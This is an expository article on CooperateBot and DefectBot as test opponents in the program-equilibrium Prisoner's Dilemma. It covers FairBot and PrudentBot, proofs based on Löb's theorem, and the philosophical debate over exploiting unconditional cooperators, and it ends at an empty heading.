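# CooperateBot and DefectBot: the Two Unconditional Test Opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma Between Programs

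## The game, the two fixed programs and what each one tests

CooperateBot and DefectBot are two very short computer programs for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which each of two players must either cooperate or defect. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever the opponent. Researchers use them as test opponents for more elaborate programs, which read the opponent's source code before choosing a move.

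The names come from LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed decision theory. In September 2011 the organiser of a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament there took "DefectBot" from an earlier article by Patrick LaVictoire, who posted as orthonormal. In April 2013, at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley, California, LaVictoire and five co-authors worked on programs that read each other's code. This work led to two papers by the same six people, listed in different orders. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the full mathematical treatment, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) is a shorter version presented for a workshop. Both papers keep the forum's names, which distinguish the two programs from the two moves, Cooperate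 and Defect.

### The ordinary game

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Each cares only about its own payoff. On a convenient scale, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

| Your payoff | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
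|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting scores 3 instead of 2, and against a defector it scores 1 instead of 0. Game theorists therefore call defecting the dominant choice. But if both players defect, each scores 1, when each would have scored 2 if both had cooperated.

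The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld describes the dilemma slightly differently in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). Each player either raises its own payoff by 1 or raises the other player's by 3. If the 3 is changed to 2, the payoffs match the table exactly. This version makes the problem easy to see, because what a player gives has no effect on what it receives from the other.

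Some writers have nonetheless defended cooperation in a single round. J. V. Howard, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, set out the argument in 1988. Two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. They will both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". It depends on the players being alike, which neither can check in the ordinary game, and Barasz and colleagues consider it controversial whether knowing that the other player has a similar mind is enough to justify cooperating. They make the stronger assumption that each player has some means of predicting the other's move.

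### When programs read each other

Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the players collect the payoffs. Access to the code matters because, as Oesterheld points out to Filan, submitting programs would change very little by itself: submitting a program that simply defects is a roundabout way of defecting. The rules would even permit a program that cooperates only when the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a", although nobody would have a reason to submit one.

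The argument for defection compares two payoffs in the same column of the table, so it treats the other player's move as fixed. When programs can read each other's code, the opponent's move can depend on yours. Submitting a different program may change the opponent's move, and the choice may then be between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

Moshe Tennenholtz studied this setting in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

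The two fixed programs give the simplest cases. In pseudocode they are:

```
CooperateBot                      DefectBot
Input: source code of X           Input: source code of X
return C                          return D
```

Both programs receive the opponent's code but don't use it. If both players submit DefectBot, each gets 1. A player who switches to any other program still faces a defector, so they get 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player gains by switching, so (DefectBot, DefectBot) is a program equilibrium.

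If both players submit CooperateBot, each gets 2, which is better than the 1 each gets if both submit DefectBot. But either player could get 3 by switching to DefectBot, so (CooperateBot, CooperateBot) is not an equilibrium. No program equilibrium contains CooperateBot, because its opponent does best by defecting. That leaves the player who submitted CooperateBot with 0, when DefectBot would have guaranteed at least 1.

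### Four tests for a program

A match against DefectBot shows whether a program avoids the payoff of 0. The most it can get is 1, by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use a more general standard, calling a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot is the simplest such opponent, so a program that cooperates with it is exploitable. But defecting against DefectBot doesn't prove that a program is unexploitable. A program that cooperates with everything except the exact text of DefectBot gets 1 in the test, but gets 0 against a DefectBot with an extra space in its code.

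CooperateBot tests whether a program takes the available 3. Since CooperateBot's move is C in any case, a program that cooperates with it gets 2 and gives up a point without obtaining anything in exchange. Whether a good player ought to take that point is a matter of argument, though the idea that it should is older than either bot. Ken Binmore, who considered players that exchange their code in 1987, wrote that rational behaviour should include the capacity to exploit an opponent's bad play. (Binmore also rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.)

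DefectBot passes both tests, scoring 1 against another DefectBot and 3 against CooperateBot, but submitting it makes no progress on the dilemma. Two more tests are therefore necessary. A program should cooperate with a copy of itself, so that each copy scores 2 instead of 1. It should also reach mutual cooperation with other conditional cooperators, which are programs by other people that cooperate with some opponents and defect against the rest.

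These requirements follow LaVictoire's list in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the forum post that announced the longer paper of the same title. LaVictoire wanted a program that is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with one particular conditional cooperator, and defects against CooperateBot. A later forum post, *Yet More Modal Combat*, recommends a different program on almost the same grounds, so people who work on the problem now seem to share these criteria.

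The oldest known program to do well on most of them is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of its own source code:

```
CliqueBot
Input: source code of X
if X = CliqueBot then return C
else return D
```

The program has to refer to its own text, which it can do by quining, a standard technique for writing code that reproduces itself. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 independently had the idea, and Tennenholtz later observed that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Each gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Defection is therefore no longer dominant, because the best reply to CliqueBot is another CliqueBot.

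The payoffs of the three programs in the first three tests are as follows. The best attainable results are 1, 3 and 2.

| Program | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 3 | 2 |

CliqueBot has a perfect row but still fails to cooperate with other conditional cooperators. Howard wrote the program in BASIC, while McAfee specified it as a formula in the language of recursion theory. LaVictoire and colleagues note that these two versions of the same idea would have defected against each other. Much smaller differences have the same effect, such as Oesterheld's examples of an extra space, or one author writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" where another writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". In each case both players get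 1, as two DefectBots would.

A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners. This helps only with partners the programmer thought of in advance. Barasz and colleagues also object that all the relevant reasoning then happens outside the program.

### What arithmetic can prove about DefectBot

A more flexible program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written. It cannot always find this out by running the opponent's code, because two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. Barasz and colleagues instead use programs that search for a proof that the opponent will make a particular move. This requires an axiom system and a way to state facts about programs within it.

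The axioms are Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. A coding scheme assigns every piece of text a number, called its Gödel number, and a player is a formula with one blank. Putting the opponent's number in the blank produces a statement about numbers, and the player cooperates if the statement is true and defects if it is false. CooperateBot is a formula that is true for every number, such as "x = x". DefectBot is the negation of such a formula, such as "x ≠ x", which is false for every number. For any given opponent, PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates and that DefectBot defects.

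Proofs are also pieces of text and have numbers, so the language of PA can express claims about what PA proves. Theכםformula □p, read "box p", is the claim that PA has a proof of p. Another such claim is that PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Adding this claim to PA as an axiom gives a stronger system, PA+1. Adding to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and so on.

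The main tool for reasoning about such claims is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if PA proves "if p is provable, then p", then PA proves p. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, illustrates it with the sentence "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". Anyone who trusts PA will accept this sentence, but if PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove the sentence.

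The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within PA, to "if L is provable, then p". Suppose that L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then p". PA also proves that L is provable, since it can verify any proof, and so PA proves p. The theorem assumes that PA proves "if p is provable, then p", which gives p. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then p", which is equivalent to L. L is therefore provable, and p follows.

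Let p be the sentence "DefectBot cooperates with X", where X is any opponent. PA proves directly from DefectBot's code that p is false, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that p is unprovable in PA. This follows from Löb's theorem, and the discussion of the lecture notes *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* shows the connection using the sentence "2 + 2 = 5". Because PA can prove that this sentence is false, "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". The same holds for p. If PA proved "p is not provable", it would also prove "if p is provable, then p", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove p. PA would therefore prove both p and its negation.

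This is a case of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, concludes more generally that if mathematics is consistent, it contains no proof of any claim of the form "claim X can't be proved". An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable would establish consistency.

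PA+1 adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects against X, so if PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates with X, it would be inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that PA never proves "DefectBot cooperates with X". In the notation of Barasz and colleagues, with DB for DefectBot, PA+1 proves ¬□[DB(X) = C], but PA does not.

The difference affects how programs fare against each other, and Barasz and colleagues call it essential. FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, defects against DefectBot because it finds no such proof. Proving that FairBot will defect requires showing that no such proof exists, which takes the extra axiom of PA+1.

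## How FairBot and PrudentBot play against the two bots

### FairBot's matches

In pseudocode, FairBot is:

```
FairBot
Input: source code of X
if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot" then return C
else return D
```

Like CliqueBot, FairBot refers to its own code by quining. It returns C only if PA proves that its opponent also returns C. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it is unexploitable.

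No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. A practical FairBot checks every proof up to a fixed length and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates. It may therefore defect against a program that would have cooperated, if every proof of that cooperation is longer than the limit. The results below are for the idealised FairBot, which has no limit on proof length.

Against DefectBot, FairBot finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects and both players get 1. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction to the subject, reduces this match to the formula □⊥, which means that FairBot would cooperate only if PA proved a contradiction (⊥).

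The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is trivial, because its code returns C on every input. FairBot therefore cooperates and both players get 2, although FairBot would get 3 by defecting.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and each copy gets 2. If both defected, each would also be matching its opponent's move, but Löb's theorem rules this out. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent does, and here the opponent is FairBot, so PA proves "if p is provable, then p". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, so both copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

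The copies do not have to share their code. Take two differently written versions, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". From the two definitions, PA proves □A → B and □B → A, where the arrow means "if … then". The proof then takes four steps:

1. PA combines the two statements into "if □A and □B, then A and B".
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part, so PA proves "if □(A and B), then □A and □B".
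3. Joining these two results, PA proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

No matching argument leads to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. To prove that FairBot₁ defects, PA would therefore have to prove that some sentence has no proof in PA, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

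Two FairBots can use different axioms, provided that both sets are strong enough to support the argument above. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. These programs cooperate even though their axioms contradict each other. Critch (2016) proved a version of the cooperation result for programs with limited proof search. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published this work in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*.

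Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A player can get 3 only by defecting while the other player cooperates, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So no program that replaces one of the FairBots can get more than the 2 that FairBot gets.

### PrudentBot's matches

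PrudentBot keeps FairBot's condition and adds another, which uses DefectBot as a probe:

```
PrudentBot
Input: source code of X
if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
   and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot" then return C
else return D
```

Before PrudentBot, LaVictoire and his coauthors had a candidate called Masquerade. LaVictoire recalls in the forum post announcing the paper that it had most of the properties they wanted but could not cooperate with the original FairBot. They found nothing better until Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had written a program that works out the result of a match from the two players' logical formulas.

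Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Its four matches go as follows.

PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and both get 1. PrudentBot's first condition for cooperating fails because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot. The second condition holds, since DefectBot defects against itself.

Against CooperateBot, the first condition holds trivially, but the second fails because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets 0.

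Against FairBot, PrudentBot's second condition holds because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that proof, so PA also proves that the second condition holds. PrudentBot's choice then depends only on the first condition, so it cooperates exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates. FairBot likewise cooperates exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot does. This is the same circular dependence as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation.

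When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, the second condition requires PA+1 to prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 proves that there is no such proof, so the condition holds. The first condition is again circular, and both copies cooperate and get 2.

### Why the DefectBot check uses PA+1

If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would cooperate with a copy of itself only if PA could prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. But the copy defects only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. The second condition therefore fails, and the two copies defect against each other. PA also cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot and this version of PrudentBot would defect against each other too.

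The weakened PrudentBot would also defect against every modal agent, just as DefectBot does. Modal agents, which include FairBot and PrudentBot, are agents whose moves depend only on what can be proved about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler modal agents. According to a comment in the 2013 forum thread, if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent, PA cannot also prove that it defects against another. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every search for a proof would succeed and the agent would make the same move against every opponent. PA can prove this much, so if it also proved that the agent makes two different moves, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. But the weakened PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates in one case and defects in another.

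PA+1 is the weakest system in the series that avoids the problem, but a stronger one lets PrudentBot cooperate with more versions of itself. A PrudentBot that uses PA for the first condition and PA+1 for the second will not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. Each program's second system has to prove the consistency of the other's first system, and PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. LaVictoire would therefore keep PA for the first condition and use PA+N, for some large N, for the second. A PrudentBot with PA and PA+100 cooperates with the standard version and with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. The change adds no risk of exploitation, because the first condition alone rules it out.

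### The results compared

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left. Each program plays all four, including a copy of itself.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot, and it gains that point against CooperateBot. Without the CooperateBot column, FairBot and PrudentBot each score 5 and DefectBot scores 3. On these results, someone who expects to face no CooperateBots has no reason to prefer PrudentBot to FairBot.

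Arbital states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, which is true against these four opponents but not against all opponents. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot*, a more recent forum post, describes a program that cooperates when PA proves that *PA proves* that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable, and by Löb's theorem it cooperates with itself. It also cooperates with FairBot, so each gets 2. PrudentBot defects against it and gets only 1. The forum user transhumanist atom understander attributes this to PrudentBot's second condition. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can't prove the same of the new program because it would have to prove its own consistency. Using PA+2 for the second condition would solve the problem for this opponent, but a family of programs called WaitFairBot causes the same problem at every level.

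### Why PrudentBot needs a third program

PrudentBot checks how its opponent would play against DefectBot, even though DefectBot is not in the match. Barasz and colleagues call this feature "a bit clunky", but they prove that some such third party is necessary.

The proof uses rank, which counts the layers of simpler agents that a modal agent consults. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot consult none, so they have rank 0, while PrudentBot consults DefectBot and has rank 1. Because a modal agent can consult only simpler agents, no two agents can be defined in terms of each other.

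The theorem (numbered 4.10 in the paper) concerns any modal agent X of rank 0. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent uses only one fact about its opponent, namely what can be proved about the opponent's move against X. Its behaviour is therefore given by a formula φ with a single input:

X(Z) = C exactly when φ(Z(X) = C).

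Against CooperateBot, the input is "true", so X cooperates exactly when φ(true) holds. Against FairBot, the input is "FairBot cooperates with X", which by FairBot's definition is equivalent to □[X(FB) = C]. The theorem assumes that PA proves X(FB) = C. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves □[X(FB) = C], which makes the input provably equivalent to "true". The formula therefore gives the same result for both opponents, and X cooperates with CooperateBot.

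FairBot cooperates only with programs whose cooperation PA can prove, so every rank-0 agent that obtains FairBot's cooperation must give up the extra point it would get by defecting against CooperateBot. To treat FairBot and CooperateBot differently, an agent has to check how they play against another program. DefectBot works for this check because FairBot defects against it and CooperateBot does not, whereas both cooperate with CooperateBot.

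### A tempting rule that fails

A natural way to avoid the third program is for a bot to check whether its opponent's move depends on its own. The bot would cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates exactly when the bot does. CooperateBot cooperates regardless, so it seems it should fail this test.

CooperateBot passes this test. "The opponent cooperates exactly when I do" combines two claims: if I cooperate, it cooperates, and if I defect, it defects. The first is always true of CooperateBot. The second is true whenever I cooperate, because in ordinary logic an "if … then" statement is true when its first part is false. The rule therefore reduces to "cooperate if PA proves that I cooperate" against CooperateBot, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it.

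A commenter in the 2013 thread ran into this trap with a "two-tiered fairbot", whose first step was to cooperate if the opponent cooperates exactly when the bot itself does. Another commenter asked about this rule on its own and learned that it is equivalent to FairBot, with the same result against every modal agent. *Is there only one FairBot* adds two more rules equivalent to FairBot. One comes from an earlier post by Slepnev. The other, by James Payor, cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then the opponent cooperates".

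The rule fails because its author meant to ask what the opponent *would* do if I defected, which is a stronger sense of "if" than the one a proof search tests. One participant in the thread thought nobody yet had a good formal account of such counterfactuals about logic. Another believed that a proposal called ambient decision theory already supplied one.

### Two alternatives from 2013

The same thread contains two proposals that do defect against CooperateBot without consulting a third program:

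- If you can prove a contradiction, defect. Otherwise, cooperate if you can prove that your move will be the same as the opponent's, and defect if you can't.
- Cooperate if you can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" and you *cannot* prove "if I defect, the opponent cooperates". Otherwise defect.

Both proposals are unexploitable and cooperate with exact copies of themselves. The second defects against CooperateBot because it easily proves that CooperateBot would cooperate in any case. But both proposals have rank 0, so by the theorem FairBot must defect against them. Each cooperates only if some proof does not exist. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, so it cannot prove that the program cooperates, and FairBot cooperates only if PA proves this. PrudentBot defects against them for the same reason. Against the four programs in the table, either proposal would score 3 +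 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, the same as DefectBot.

Their author accepted the result but argued that FairBot unfairly punishes the new programs for what they would do if FairBot's proof system were inconsistent. An inconsistent system would prove that every opponent cooperates, which would make FairBot a CooperateBot, and the right response would be to defect. The new programs would do so, but they would cooperate with a consistent FairBot if it cooperated with them. FairBot cannot prove that its own system is consistent, so it cannot rule out the case in which they defect.

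LaVictoire found this interesting but still felt strongly that a good decision theory should achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. That is an appeal to intuition, and another commenter pointed out that many other equilibria give both players the same payoff. The defence explains why the cooperation breaks down, but a player using these programs still gets only 1 against an ordinary FairBot, while a player using PrudentBot gets 2.

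The first proposal also has a practical problem. If two copies search for proofs up to slightly different lengths, they may no longer cooperate. A proof that one copy cooperates would also show that that copy had found no contradiction, and such proofs are too long for the other copy to find.

A third suggestion in the thread was to search first for short proofs that the opponent is exploitable, and then for longer proofs of mutual cooperation. This might work against opponents that search for long enough proofs. But a proof that the first search fails must be at least as long as the proofs in that search, so the program could never cooperate with an opponent that stops searching at that length.

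### Later replacements for the DefectBot probe

People have kept looking for a more natural test. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post that others were citing by March 2026, explains cooperation using Payor's version of FairBot. A commenter on the post called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked" and proposed SharkBot, which keeps Payor's condition and adds a second: that the opponent might defect if SharkBot provably defected. SharkBot is meant to exploit opponents whose move would stay the same.

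The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot, but gave no proof. The theorem about rank-0 agents rules this combination out. SharkBot has rank 0 because its conditions concern only the two players, so if FairBot cooperates with it, SharkBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Another participant pointed out that SharkBot's extra condition requires certain proofs not to exist, which other programs cannot verify.

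The post's author proposed a PrudentBot in the same style. The new program would cooperate if it could prove both that the opponent cooperates given a proof that the new program cooperates, and that the opponent defects given a proof that the new program defects. The author later found a problem in the match against FairBot that "seems fatal". FairBot's defection in the second case follows only if PA is consistent, which the new program could not prove. The author took this to explain why the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

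Another proposal in that discussion compares the lengths of proofs. The program first finds the shortest proof that it can get mutual cooperation. It then searches somewhat further for a proof that it could defect and still have the opponent cooperate, and it cooperates if it finds none. The limit on the second search is meant to let an opponent check that the program will not switch to defecting. The theorem does not rule out this design, because the design compares proof lengths and a modal agent's formula cannot. But nobody in the discussion proved that it works, and its proposer warned that it "could easily break".

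## The argument for defecting against CooperateBot, and the objections

PrudentBot's one-point lead over FairBot comes entirely from defecting against CooperateBot. The argument that a good program should do this has four steps:

1. CooperateBot returns C on every input, so its move is the same whatever program you submit.
2. Cooperating therefore obtains nothing in exchange. As LaVictoire and colleagues put it, cooperating is "not necessary for enticing CooperateBot to cooperate back".
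3. Defecting gives you 3, and cooperating gives you 2.
4. If you care only about your own payoff, you should defect.

This argument resembles the familiar one for defecting against everyone, which treats the other player's move as fixed. CooperateBot's move really is fixed, as anyone can confirm by reading its code. When a program plays a copy of itself, the two moves always match, so it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. No program can get more than 2 against FairBot either.

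### What three decision theories recommend

Philosophers disagree about whether to cooperate with a copy of yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. An evidential reasoner compares the payoffs to expect given each move. Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates given that you cooperate, and q the probability that it cooperates given that you defect. The expected payoffs are:

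- cooperating: 2p
- defecting: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Cooperating is better when p − q is more than ½. Against an exact copy, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. Against CooperateBot, p and q are both 1, so cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 3.

A causal reasoner counts only the effects that a move brings about. If your move has no effect on the opponent's, p and q are equal and defecting is always better by one point. The blog Technically Exists (2024) applies this to "psychological twins", who know that they will always behave identically. Their moves match for logical reasons and neither causes the other, so causal decision theory still recommends defecting, and each twin gets 1. (Submitting a program is different, because FairBot reads it. Even a causal reasoner would therefore submit a program that cooperates with FairBot.)

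According to LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, logical decision theory tells you to decide as if you were choosing the output of your own decision algorithm. Twins run the same algorithm, so this choice determines both moves, and cooperating is better. CooperateBot neither runs your algorithm nor predicts its output, so the choice determines only your own move.

| Theory | Against a copy | Against CooperateBot |
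|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defect | Defect |
| Evidential | Cooperate | Defect |
| Logical | Cooperate | Defect |

The encyclopedia also relates the dilemma to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a small prize in an open box, and puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to take the closed box alone. If the prizes are 1 and 2, and each of two players fills the other's closed box only by cooperating, their payoffs are exactly those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. CooperateBot is like a player who always fills the closed box without predicting anything, so you lose nothing by taking both boxes.

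The theories can disagree again if you are unsure whether the opponent is CooperateBot. Suppose it is a copy of you with probability k and otherwise CooperateBot. Cooperating gives 2 in both cases, while defecting gives 3 − 2k on average. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate if k is more than ½, but a causal reasoner should still defect. Reading the opponent's code removes this uncertainty.

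### Exploiting bad play

When Binmore demanded that a rational player be able to exploit bad play, he was criticizing players who assume that everyone reasons as they do. In the passage Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares them to a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that his play was "correct" and would have won against opponents who also played correctly. The criticism applies to anyone who extends Howard's argument for cooperation to CooperateBot. Howard's two players cooperate because they reason alike, and CooperateBot does not reason. FairBot makes a smaller mistake by passing up a point it could safely take.

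In a single round, submitting CooperateBot is clearly bad play. Scott Alexander discusses an apparent exception on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Early Christians, he writes, followed the "doomed COOPERATE-BOT strategy and took over the world". They gave charity to pagans as well as to each other, and nursed pagans during a plague at considerable risk to themselves. Alexander suggests several explanations, which he calls weak. For example, kindness to outsiders may attract converts, and a movement that tolerates free-riders saves the effort of keeping them out. He also describes the Quakers of Pennsylvania, who made a series of compromises and in 1755 resigned from government so that others could fight a war.

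Alexander's explanations depend on a movement growing over time, which can't happen in a one-shot game. His essay is also about whether unconditional cooperators benefit from cooperating, which is a separate question from how to treat them. Even if the Christians' generosity helped them to spread, a pagan who accepted their care and gave nothing back was still better off in that exchange.

### The cold virus and the rock

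Some people would count FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue. Barasz and colleagues reply that it is too tempting to think of the programs as people, and they offer a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would prefer to stay at home so that you don't infect your friends. But the virus also has a "choice": it could mutate and make you so ill that you have to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Going out helps the virus to spread, so it counts as cooperating. On the usual scale, your payoffs would be:

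| | The virus stays mild | The virus mutates |
|---|---|---|
| You go out and infect your friends (cooperate) | 2 | 0 |
| You stay at home (defect) | 3 | 1 |

If you know that a mild virus is very unlikely to mutate into a more severe one, it is in effect a CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends in return for it staying mild.

The example is contrived, as the paper says. A footnote adds that for most of history, making the host sicker has given a cold virus fewer chances to spread, so a real virus would usually gain nothing by "defecting". But the example supports a more general premise, that the world isn't divided into agents and non-agents. Things as different as viruses and governments behave in ways that look goal-directed, and with enough imagination almost any of them could be a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire's forum post extends the point to any natural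 phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions. He doesn't want programs to make concessions to "rocks that happened not to fall on them", because a program that cooperated with every harmless object would lose a point each time for no benefit.

An obvious response is to repay only opponents that are agents rather than objects. Barasz and colleagues in effect divide opponents instead by whether their moves depend on predictions of what others will do. They say that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. This test is easier to apply than a definition of agency, but it puts a person who is kind to everyone in the same class as a rock. The intuition about the cold virus doesn't obviously carry over to that person. People may feel free to "defect" against a virus because its interests don't matter to them, whether or not it can predict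 anything.

### The moral objection

Taking advantage of someone who trusts you seems wrong. CooperateBot can't suffer from a low score, but the player who submitted it gets 0 instead of 2 if you defect, so the warning against treating programs as people doesn't remove the objection.

The usual reply is that the payoffs already include everything a player cares about. If you care enough about the other player to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, you are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the argument for defecting doesn't apply. Barasz and colleagues make this point about anyone who cares about viruses as much as about healthy friends, and LaVictoire makes it about cases where you care about the welfare of something that can't respond to your choices.

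*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why the reply is easy to miss. The standard story measures payoffs in years in prison and asks people to pretend to be selfish. But most people have some sympathy for the other prisoner and don't really prefer to betray someone who stays silent. Yudkowsky therefore replaces the other prisoner with a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined being that values only paperclips and feels neither pleasure nor pain. Both sides want a substance that can cure a fatal human disease or be turned into paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves 2 billion people and makes 2 paperclips, while mutual defection saves 1 billion and makes 1. If only the humans defect, 3 billion people are saved and no paperclips are made. If only the paperclip maximizer defects, it gets 3 paperclips and nobody is saved.

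Yudkowsky leaves open what the humans should do, because the other side may be reasoning the same way. If the humans knew that the other side would cooperate regardless, the case for defecting would be very strong, since cooperating would sacrifice a billion lives for two paperclips.

Sympathy for the other player changes the game only if it is strong enough. Suppose you value your own payoff plus w times the other player's. Cooperating with CooperateBot is then worth 2 + 2w to you, and defecting is worth 3, so you should cooperate if w is more than ½. With less concern for the other player, you still face the dilemma. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, makes the more general point that the Prisoner's Dilemma allows for some benevolence, provided that each player still prefers to defect.

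Guilt can also make you want to match the other player's move. This happens if it lowers your payoff for exploiting a cooperator by more than one point but doesn't lower your payoff for defecting against a defector. When both players feel this way, the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

The reply therefore answers people who object out of sympathy or guilt, but not those who think we owe fairness to a trusting partner whatever our preferences. They can accept that defecting would satisfy all their preferences, sympathy included, and still believe it is wrong. One could include the duty in the payoffs, but they would then no longer represent what the player wants. The advice to defect in a true Prisoner's Dilemma would also become nearly trivial, because it would apply only where defecting was already permissible.

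Defenders of the argument can ask why anyone should act on a duty that serves none of their preferences. The philosopher David Gauthier raised this kind of question in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from rational self-interest. In *Moral Artifice*, Gauthier (1988) quotes one of his critics, Jean Hampton, who agreed that anyone who believes in the objective value of human beings must explain what reason people have to respect it. Others reject this demand and, as Mintoff describes them, refuse to justify morality by appeal to each person's own reasons. The argument for defecting shows which move best satisfies a player's preferences, but it doesn't settle this dispute. LaVictoire and colleagues claim only that defecting is more reasonable for a rational agent.

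### Gauthier, Danielson and the "moral monster"

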